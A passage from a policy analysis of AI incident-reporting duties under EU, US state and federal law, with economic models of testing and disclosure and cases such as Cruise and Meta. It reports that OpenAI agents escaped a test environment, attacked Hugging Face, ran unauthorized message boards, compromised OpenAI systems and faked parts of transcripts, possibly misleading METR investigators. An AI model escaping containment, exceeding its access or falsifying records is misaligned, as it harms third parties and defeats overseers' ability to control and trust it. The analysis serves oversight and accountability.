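The case for a duty to report looks fairly weak on the wording alone, but stronger with the official guidance. The Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the code of practice sets a separate five-day deadline for them. But Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's guidance isn't binding. A court could decide that the Commission had added a kind of harm that legislators left out of the definition.

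The attack also began in a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Euronews asked whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. A developer could argue that the exemption protects an unreleased model even after it escapes. The better argument is probably that a test no longer counts as laboratory testing once the model is running on somebody else's servers, because otherwise the least predictable models would be the ones exempt from reporting.

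OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on the posts on a German wiki or on its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty to report narrowly, and acknowledges that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

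OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, though it may not have been required to. If the AI Office's requests for information concerned that attack, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, OpenAI then had to answer further questions about it. Such questions aren't a punishment, and a regulator that never followed up would be of little use. But a developer with a borderline case might decide to interpret the reporting requirement narrowly to avoid them.

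### No general duty under US federal law

No federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

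Older laws cover some cases. Companies listed on a stock exchange, including AI developers, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely financial impact. The rule is aimed at breaches of the company's own systems, so it does not clearly cover a case where the company's model breaks into someone else's. The company also decides what is material, and a near miss would rarely qualify.

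Every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. That duty wouldn't apply to a model that reached only code or public statistics.

The FTC can act against a developer that misrepresents how safe its products are, for instance by hiding a known weakness. This gives developers a reason not to conceal problems, but it can also make disclosure risky, because a developer that advertised strong safeguards and then reports that they failed has supplied evidence that the advertisement was wrong. The FTC decides whether to treat the report as a correction or an admission.

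Criminal liability is uncertain. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and Fischer and Presta think no one is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself. Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could instead argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. A detailed report on which warnings staff saw, and when, would be directly relevant to that argument.

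The FRONTIER Act is one of several proposals before Congress. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack. As introduced, it would require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Its definition of these incidents is much broader than California's because it includes loss of control, unauthorized access to weights and deception of the developer, even if nobody is hurt. Developers would therefore probably have to report an escape from a test environment.

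The bill would also override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. It would not give the department power to demand documents about an incident, so officials would depend on what the developer chose to report. Because the duty to report would be broad but the bill gives no power to investigate, developers could file many short reports, few of them useful.

Meanwhile, the White House has relied on instructions and promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September, committing to four layers of controls and audits, according to Fischer and Presta. The White House task force's October demand for immediate disclosure and the three agencies' voluntary practices, which cover near misses, go further than any of the state laws. No statute backs these measures, so it's unclear what a developer would lose by ignoring them,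 apart from the government's goodwill.

### Does reporting raise or lower a developer's exposure?

SB 53 fines a developer for failing to report an incident, failing to publish or send required documents, making misleading statements, or breaking its own published safety framework, but not for the incident itself. In the reporting inequality, r and f are therefore zero for an incident that involved no such violation, and k is at most $1 million.

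A $1 million fine for staying silent outweighs only small costs of reporting. If a silent developer has a 10% chance of being caught, reporting is cheaper only when lawsuits, lost business and other costs of publicity total less than about $111,000. A frontier developer's legal fees alone might exceed that. A developer with revenue of $500 million or less has the same duty to report but can't be fined under SB 53 for ignoring it.

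A report could also increase a developer's legal exposure in California. If a developer promises in its safety framework to run hacking tests offline, and then reports that a test machine was online, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the broken promise. SB 53 ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation and doesn't list self-reporting as a reason to reduce it. A developer that misses the 15-day deadline and reports two months later faces the same maximum penalty as one that never reports. The attorney general might well go easier on the first, but the statute doesn't require it.

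Developers face similar exposure to fines in New York, with a slightly stronger incentive to report. A $3 million fine for a repeat violation raises the break-even point from $111,000 to about $333,000. The state's new AI office can also write rules requiring additional reports if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. It could presumably require reports of some near misses this way, but the statute doesn't explicitly let the office waive fines that the attorney general seeks.

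Illinois's audits may encourage reporting more than its fines do. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The requirement starts in 2028, and fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. If audits raised the chance of discovering an unreported incident from 10% to 50%, a $3 million fine would outweigh up to $3 million in other costs of reporting, nine times as much as before. Auditors would have to search the developer's logs to find such incidents, but they might only check that it had a reporting procedure.

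The EU's fines are large enough to matter, but they also apply to violations that a report might reveal. Suppose a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, which can be fined at most €300 million, discovers a serious incident that it caused by neglecting its duty to reduce risks. It expects a €50 million fine for that neglect and €20 million in other costs if the facts come out. The chance of discovery is again 10%. If the AI Office fines the neglect equally whether or not the developer reports it, reporting costs €70 million. Silence would have a higher expected cost only if the extra fine for concealment exceeded €630 million, more than twice the maximum for all violations together.

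If the AI Office instead waived the €50 million for developers that report, an extra concealment fine of €130 million would be enough, and the total of €180 million would fit under the maximum. The Commission could therefore make reporting cheaper than staying silent in this example without any change to the Act. But it could also use the same powers to fine a developer that reports, while one that stays silent goes undetected. A developer with a violation to report can't determine in advance from Article 101 which outcome to expect.

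## Could penalties discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities?

Penalties could discourage testing if they depend on what a developer knew, because a developer that never runs a test has no results to report, act on or hide. Economists have worked out how this can happen, and former employees have accused Meta of avoiding research for a similar reason. There is very little evidence so far that frontier developers have cut their tests to avoid liability.

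A typical disclosure law prohibits a developer from hiding a dangerous finding but not from skipping the test that would reveal it, even though both leave everyone else equally ignorant. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and tells a regulator that it can't. The developer has lied, and its test records or staff could expose the lie. If it had never run the test, it could truthfully say that it knew of no such ability.

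### What a finding costs

A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to build safeguards, delay a release while competitors go ahead, and disclose the result, even if the model never hurts anyone. If the model later causes harm, the test report helps prove that the developer knew of the danger.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger. If it does, the developer will spend $50 million to deal with the danger. If the developer releases the model untested, an undetected danger has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in liability. Testing therefore costs $11 million on average (1 + 0.2 × 50), while skipping the test costs $2 million (0.2 × 0.1 × 100). A developer that cares only about its expected cost will test only if the penalty for not testing is at least $9 million. This assumes that the test catches every danger, that acting on the finding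 prevents the harm, and that the regulator always notices a missing test. If the regulator noticed only half the time, the penalty would have to be at least $18 million.

Once the developer has a finding, ignoring it would cost only $10 million in expected liability, while acting on it would cost $50 million. So the developer will act only if ignoring a known danger costs it at least another $40 million on average, perhaps through punitive damages or prosecution. That threat makes developers act on what they find, but it also makes them reluctant to test. Fining developers for the finding itself would be worse, since a $20 million fine for each dangerous finding would raise the average cost of testing to $15 million.

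Liability for the harm encourages testing, as long as the developer must pay whether or not it knew of the danger. If testing costs $11 million and an undetected danger has a 2% chance of costing the developer $550 million, the expected loss from not testing equals the cost of the test. A penalty for not testing is justified if the harm would exceed $550 million and the developer would escape paying for most of it, for example by going bankrupt. If the harm were only $100 million, society would be spending $11 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million.

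### How a shallow test defeats the penalty

A developer can avoid a penalty for not testing by running a poor test. It might try a few questions, give the model no tools, or stop after a handful of attempts. Suppose such a test costs $200,000 and catches one danger in ten. The developer then expects to spend $1 million on findings and $1.8 million on liability for the dangers it missed, for a total of $3 million including the test.

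| Rule | No test | Shallow test | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | $2 million | $3 million | $11 million |
| $9 million penalty for not testing | $11 million | $3 million | $11 million |
| $9 million penalty for anything less than the full test | $11 million | $12 million | $11 million |

Under the second rule, the developer chooses the shallow test, and raising the penalty to $900 million would not change that choice. The third rule works only if the regulator can tell a full test from a shallow one.

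*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) describes a similar problem among sellers who choose which test to take and whether to reveal the result. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller failed, got no clear result or took no test. In the model, sellers prefer accurate tests to noisy ones, but among simple pass/fail tests they choose ones that are too easy to pass. A minimum standard would give buyers better information but lead fewer sellers to take the test. In the model, less testing is a saving, but for AI it would be a drawback, so a demanding standard would have to be compulsory.

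### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller does better by testing and publishing. When the law requires disclosure and sellers obey it, silence means only that the seller did not test, so buyers have no reason to assume the worst. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

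*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) develops the argument for the case where firms have to pay for their tests. In a simplified version with invented figures, half of all products are safe and half are dangerous. A firm earns $100 million if buyers know its product is safe, $40 million if they know it is dangerous, and $70 million if they know only the average risk.

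- **Mandatory disclosure.** A firm that tests earns $100 million or $40 million with equal probability, or $70 million on average. A firm that doesn't test also earns $70 million, so testing gains it nothing.
- **Voluntary disclosure.** Suppose testing is cheap enough for two thirds of firms to do it. Half of those find a danger and stay silent, as do the firms that didn't test. A silent firm is equally likely to be either kind, so buyers' suspicion reduces its earnings to $55 million. A firm that tests earns $100 million or $55 million, or $77.5 million on average. Testing is therefore worth $22.5 million to it.

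In the full model, testing always has more value under voluntary disclosure, though it has some under mandatory disclosure too, because a firm can adjust its price to what it learns. But voluntary disclosure also lets firms keep bad news from buyers. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can serve the public better, and they could not find a simple way to tell which. Shavell had earlier concluded, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable and that voluntary disclosure encourages too much spending on information.

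Both models concern buyers who want to know about the product, which fits AI poorly. Most victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen would never have been the developer's customers, so customers' suspicion would put less pressure on a developer to test. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a firm chooses its precautions before it learns how dangerous its product is, so the information only helps people decide what to buy. The main reason to test a frontier model is to fix it or hold it back, so skipping a test could do much more harm than in their model.

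They also find that the disclosure rule makes no difference if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, even if they were careful. Buyers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. But a frontier developer probably couldn't compensate everyone after a catastrophe.

### Fining the company that didn't look

The Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After the company disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use the case in *Environmental Self-Auditing* to explain why companies avoid auditing themselves. An audit creates documents and informs employees, and both can lead a regulator to any problems the company doesn't fix.

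Like Arlen and Kraakman, they favor a higher fine for companies that didn't investigate. They would set both fines so that the expected fine equals the harm. If the regulator detects 30% of violations at companies that investigated and 15% at those that didn't, the fine should be about 3.3 times the harm for the first group and 6.7 times for the second. Investigating then no longer raises the fine a company can expect to pay.

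Regulators often can't see whether a company investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using the way a violation came to light as a clue. In their example, the regulator finds a revealing document in 70% of the cases it detects at companies that investigated, and in 20% of those at other companies. It should fine a company one and a third times the harm if it finds such a document, and eight times the harm if it doesn't. (The article gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, but the sums work only with one and a third.)

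Ordinary criminal enforcement punishes a company more severely if it knew about a problem and didn't fix it, so a prosecutor would normally treat a developer's internal test report as proof that the developer knew. Pfaff and Sanchirico's reasoning implies almost the reverse, that the regulator should also count the report in the developer's favor because it shows that the developer looked for problems.

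Their model treats investigating as a yes-or-no choice and assumes that an investigation always reveals the whole problem. A test for dangerous capabilities can easily miss an ability that more attempts or better tools would have revealed, so a regulator that rewarded any test report would receive many shallow ones. The regulator would also have to estimate how much testing raises the chance of detection, which would be very hard with so few frontier developers.

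### What former researchers say happened at Meta

In 2021, the former product manager Frances Haugen leaked internal research from Facebook, now Meta, and told Congress that the company's products were harming teenagers. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at the company from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that it responded by taking control of its research (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He says that researchers on sensitive topics needed lawyers' approval for their plans, data and reports. He also says that Meta softened or erased findings and had recordings and notes destroyed, which would mean it hid results.

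Whistleblowers also allege that Meta kept researchers from collecting some data on harm. In Sattizahn's first studies of Meta's virtual reality headsets, 44% of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. He says Meta then removed questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. Cayce Savage, who specialized in youth safety, said the company told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*.

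Meta denies the allegations. A spokeswoman called them a "predetermined and false narrative" based on cherry-picked examples and said the company stood by its researchers' work, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst later gave a Tennessee jury a different reason for keeping research internal, saying the leak had shown him that outsiders would misinterpret and misrepresent it.

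Courts have disagreed about some of the evidence. A judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research, specifically to limit the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She needed only probable cause to rule that Meta couldn't keep this advice secret, under the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. In January 2026, a federal judge in California declined to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026). In July, the DC appeals court refused to overturn the first ruling, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the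 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

Fear of liability may also keep a finding from the person who could act on it. In a California trial, state lawyers revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation to minimize the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". He testified that he had not known about this, according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*.

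It's unclear whether Meta did less safety research overall after 2021, because none of these accounts gives the number of studies before and after the leak. Sattizahn says Meta had already put user engagement ahead of safety before the leak, so liability may not be the only explanation. Still, if he is right about the missing questions, Meta avoided learning something because the knowledge was dangerous for the company. The pressure came from a leak, Congress and lawsuits, so a regulator's promise of leniency would have removed little of it.

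### Have AI developers tested less?

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it dropped or weakened a dangerous-capability test because of legal risk. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 because of the break-ins. Developers then searched their old test records more thoroughly, which they probably would not have done if official scrutiny had already made them prefer not to know.

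This evidence is limited, partly because reviewing old records is different from designing a new test that might show a model can help build a weapon. A developer that skipped a test to avoid liability would have little reason to disclose that. If a published assessment doesn't mention a capability, outsiders can't tell whether the developer never tested for it or left out the result. State laws require summaries only of the assessments a developer chose to carry out. A developer may also drop a test from the next model's report for an innocent reason, such as the test becoming too easy to be informative.

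### Protection, required tests and outside evaluators

Protecting developers that disclose dangerous findings before any harm occurs would make testing cheaper, but probably still more expensive than not testing. Suppose $15 million of the $50 million cost of a finding comes from fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, and the rest from safeguards and delay. Even if protection removed the whole $15 million, the full test would cost $8 million on average, compared with $2 million for not testing. The penalty for not testing would then need to be $6 million, instead of $9 million, to close the gap. Without any penalty, testing would be cheaper only if a finding cost less than $5 million.

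Too much protection can make companies less careful. By 2000, 21 US states had passed laws to keep companies' environmental self-audits out of court, and some also offered immunity. The economists Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it by giving companies less reason to prevent it. States chose their own laws, so other differences between them may account for some of these results.

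An AI rule could follow the limited version by stopping a regulator from using a finding to penalize a developer that disclosed it promptly and acted on it. The protection would not cover a developer that released the model without resolving the danger. Victims could still sue if the model later hurt them.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers share evaluation results and evidence of dangerous capabilities with governments, independent experts and one another. Only developers that contributed information would receive any. This would give developers a reason to test, although a developer could presumably contribute shallow results and receive better ones from others.

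Required minimum tests deal with the problem more directly, because developers can't lawfully skip them. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control what firms learn, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do that. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. A rule for frontier models would have to specify the version of the model, the tools it could use and the number of attempts. It would need frequent updates and would still miss dangers that nobody had thought of.

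Outside evaluators can judge whether a test was thorough, which a written rule can't do, but their judgments may be less reliable if the developer hires them. Dranove and Jin point out that bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and that car inspectors may pass failing cars to attract more business. A developer that hires several evaluators and publishes only the best result will look safer than it is, even if every evaluator is honest. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluators and receiving all their results. It could also test the evaluators by giving them a model with a known dangerous capability and seeing whether they find it, much as local motor vehicle departments check car inspectors anonymously.

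## How can hiding an incident be made to cost more than reporting it?

Regulators can make hiding an incident more expensive by raising the chance of discovery (p in the reporting inequality) or by adding a penalty for concealment (k). Each makes the other more effective, because a company pays the concealment penalty only if somebody finds out.

### Employees who know what happened

Several employees usually know about an incident at a frontier developer. Suppose 20 know, and each has a 2% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, there is about a 33% chance that at least one will tell. If better legal protection raised each employee's chance to 5%, the combined chance would rise to about 64%. For a company with $20 million in other costs and no fine for the incident itself, the concealment penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile would then fall from about $40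 million to $11 million. But the company could respond by telling fewer people. If only three employees knew, the combined chance would be about 14% even with the better protection.

California's SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the act, including a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident. It also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this group could include most people who work on safety or only a few specialists, and that a court may have to decide which.

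The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, also helps employees in court. A dismissed employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

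These protections have large gaps. According to LawAI, the state can fine a developer only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, although the employee can also sue for damages. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous behavior, have no protection. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed them from the bill and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Near misses are another gap, because an engineer who sees a model escape from a test environment without doing damage has usually seen neither a violation of SB 53 nor a catastrophic risk.

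SB 53 also protects only reports made to certain recipients, mainly the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who can act on the problem. It does not protect reports to outside research groups. OpenAI reportedly fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, and the researchers say they shared nothing confidential, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees more reluctant to talk to outsiders.

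Federal law offers little more. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill, would protect employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no 50-casualty threshold. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would also cover contractors, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

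The EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive covers contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members, who often work in the same industry. But it protects only reports about breaches of the law, so an employee who reports a near miss that broke no rule may have no more protection in Europe than in California.

### Should whistleblowers be paid?

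AI researchers can lose a lot of money by speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Protection from dismissal alone can't offset such a loss, but a reward could.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of SB 53's maximum fine would be at most $300,000 per violation, much less than Kokotajlo had at stake. Reporting a near miss that led to no fine would earn no reward. A reward for AI whistleblowers would need to come from larger penalties or be a fixed payment from public funds.

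The evidence on rewards is mixed. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in 2010 that employees had exposed 41% of the corporate frauds they studied in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. In healthcare, people who reveal fraud against the government can often collect a share of the money it recovers. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other respects, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. British financial regulators reviewed the American reward programs in 2014 and found no empirical evidence that payments led to more or better disclosures.

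One objection is that rewards encourage employees to bypass their employer, which may be the only party able to stop a dangerous test within the hour. US auto safety law generally requires employees to report internally first if the company has a channel that protects them, with exceptions such as a reasonable fear of retaliation. Even with this requirement, a former Hyundai engineer received more than $24 million in 2021 for exposing the company's handling of engine defects. The SEC does not require internal reporting, but if employees who report internally come to the agency within 120 days, it treats their report as made on the date they told their employer.

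But internal reports don't always work. Constantin describes a letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, say that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. A rule that employees must report to their employer first should therefore let them go to a regulator soon afterward, especially if a test is still running.

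An employee might also wait to report a near miss until it becomes a serious incident with a larger fine. The SEC can reduce a whistleblower's award for unreasonable delay, and an AI whistleblower program could do the same.

### Audits, logs and victims

Auditors can find a hidden incident without an employee brave enough to report it, but only if they look in the right place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside the companies. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations instead, and no longer overrides stronger state laws.

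An auditor who finds an incident must also be free to report it. Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). As Bot Mutiny describes the bill, those risks seem to be limited to catastrophes, so an evaluator who discovered a concealed break-in might have no duty to report it.

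Auditors also need records. An auditor who samples 5% of test runs has only a 5% chance of finding an incident confined to one run. But Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts for incidents, so an auditor with the same access and tools could presumably check nearly all of a developer's transcripts, but only if the developer has kept them. The EU code of practice requires signatories to keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute. That helps an investigator who already knows about an incident, but a rule against concealment would have to cover ordinary logs too.

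Sidhu and colleagues warn that keeping logs of users' activity raises privacy concerns and that the memory systems of AI agents may not preserve enough to trace an incident. Regulators could begin with logs of internal tests, which contain less private data and cover the activity outsiders see least. Developers would need to store the logs where their models can't alter them.

Victims can expose an incident without the developer's help, but only if they notice it. Hugging Face noticed, and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The EU code requires developers to give outsiders a clear channel for reporting incidents, which would help a victim who suspects a particular company.

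### What METR could and couldn't check

OpenAI invited METR to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher in the dispute over the firings, spent six days at OpenAI. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorized message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

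METR's access improved during the investigation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR asked about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a much broader set. METR estimates that it ended up with just over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board.

Several important matters remained out of reach.

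- The investigators couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data.
- The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, although agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13.
- They had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes.

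The June alert fell within the agreed period, but virtually all the records METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later.

METR also had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. Agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the published report and limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

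METR's investigators say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation faces this limit. The Alabama attorney general, who didn't need one, sent OpenAI a subpoena in the same week, according to Axios.

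METR's work is good evidence about what the agents did but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was candid, because it mostly didn't cover the company's own conduct. To detect concealment, an investigator would need the power to choose the period to examine, question staff privately and copy records without having the developer select them.

### What Cruise told regulators about its robotaxi crash

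On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour, according to GM Authority's *GM's Cruise to Pay $1.5M Penalty* (2024). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met with regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* gives a similar account. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that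 staff who knew about the dragging had relied on the video to show it instead of mentioning it.

Cruise's written reports were also incomplete. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports and filed a corrected version the following month. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise.

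The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing danger to the public and misrepresentations about safety. Insurance Journal (2024) correctly calls this a suspension, though ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024) says the DMV revoked the license. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Its chief executive left, it cut about a quarter of its staff, and three financial penalties followed.

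| Authority | Year | Payment | Reason | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | 2024 | $112,500 | Incomplete information about the crash | None listed here |
| NHTSA | 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports | Two years of extra reporting and quarterly meetings, with an optional third year |
| Justice Department | 2024 | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation | Prosecution deferred for three years |

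EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations* reports the state fine. In an agreement with the Justice Department that November, Cruise admitted filing the false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

### The omission compared with the crash

The three penalties for poor reporting add up to about $2.1 million. No regulator appears to have fined Cruise for the crash itself, although the company reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. In fines alone, the omission cost more than the crash, which is what a regulator would want. But $2.1 million is very little for a company whose business depended on public trust.

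Losing the permits was far more expensive. It's impossible to say how much of that loss the omission caused, because the DMV also considered the cars unsafe and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day. Still, the power to suspend a permit is a much stronger threat than a capped fine. SB 53 gives California no comparable power over AI developers.

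The case also shows the limits of the reporting inequality. Cruise's cars recorded video that regulators could request, so regulators were always likely to find out what happened, but Cruise still left out the most important fact. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and didn't find that staff had set out to mislead them. Cruise's later admission to prosecutors is hard to reconcile with the firm's account. If haste and bad judgment contributed, a larger fine might have helped less than requiring a senior executive to sign a form stating what the car did after the collision.

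### England's duty of candor

English hospitals have a broader duty than Cruise had, because they must also tell the person they harmed. Since 2014, when an incident in a patient's care causes death or more than minor harm, a National Health Service hospital trust must promptly tell the patient or family, apologize, and follow up in writing. Parliament extended the duty to other health and care providers in 2015, but it generally doesn't cover near misses.

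A court can fine a healthcare provider only up to £2,500 for failing to notify a patient properly. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a Plymouth hospital trust admitted that it had not been open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy went wrong. It paid £12,565, most of it in legal costs.

Compliance seems poor. In 2024, the government surveyed patients, staff and others, and fewer than a quarter of respondents thought that providers complied with the duty correctly. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't tell us how often providers break the duty. But it gives little reason to think that a legal duty changes much if breaking it carries almost no penalty.

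One feature of the English duty worth copying is that patients can check the explanation they receive against what they remember, request medical records and complain to the regulator. If AI developers had to notify the organizations their models broke into, those organizations could likewise examine their own systems and challenge an incomplete account.

### Late confessions and trivial reports

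Heavy penalties for late reports may lead a company that has missed the deadline to say nothing. Suppose the penalty for concealment is $100 million, the chance of discovery is 50%, and the company loses another $20 million if the incident becomes known, whether through discovery or its own report. Reporting on time then costs $20 million, and silence costs $60 million on average. If the regulator also charges late reporters the full $100 million, reporting late costs $120 million, twice the average cost of silence.

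The solution is a smaller penalty that rises with delay. In this example, a company will still come forward as long as the late penalty is below $40 million. A regulator could start at $1 million and add more each week, so that reporting today always costs less than reporting next month. Companies would then still have a reason to file late reports like OpenAI's notice to Australia. This works only while hidden incidents are likely to be discovered, which is another reason to make developers keep their logs.

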